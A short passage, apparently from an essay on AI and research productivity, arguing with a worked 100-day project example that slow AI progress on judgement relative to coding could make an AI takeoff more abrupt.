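The gap could also make a takeoff more abrupt. Today, halving the time spent on judgement in the 100-day project would save 15 days and raise the pace by 18 per cent. Once AI has made everything else instant, the same improvement would double the pace. If AI improves quickly at coding but slowly at judgement, a laboratory could see only modest gains for a while, then a steep acceleration when judgement improves.
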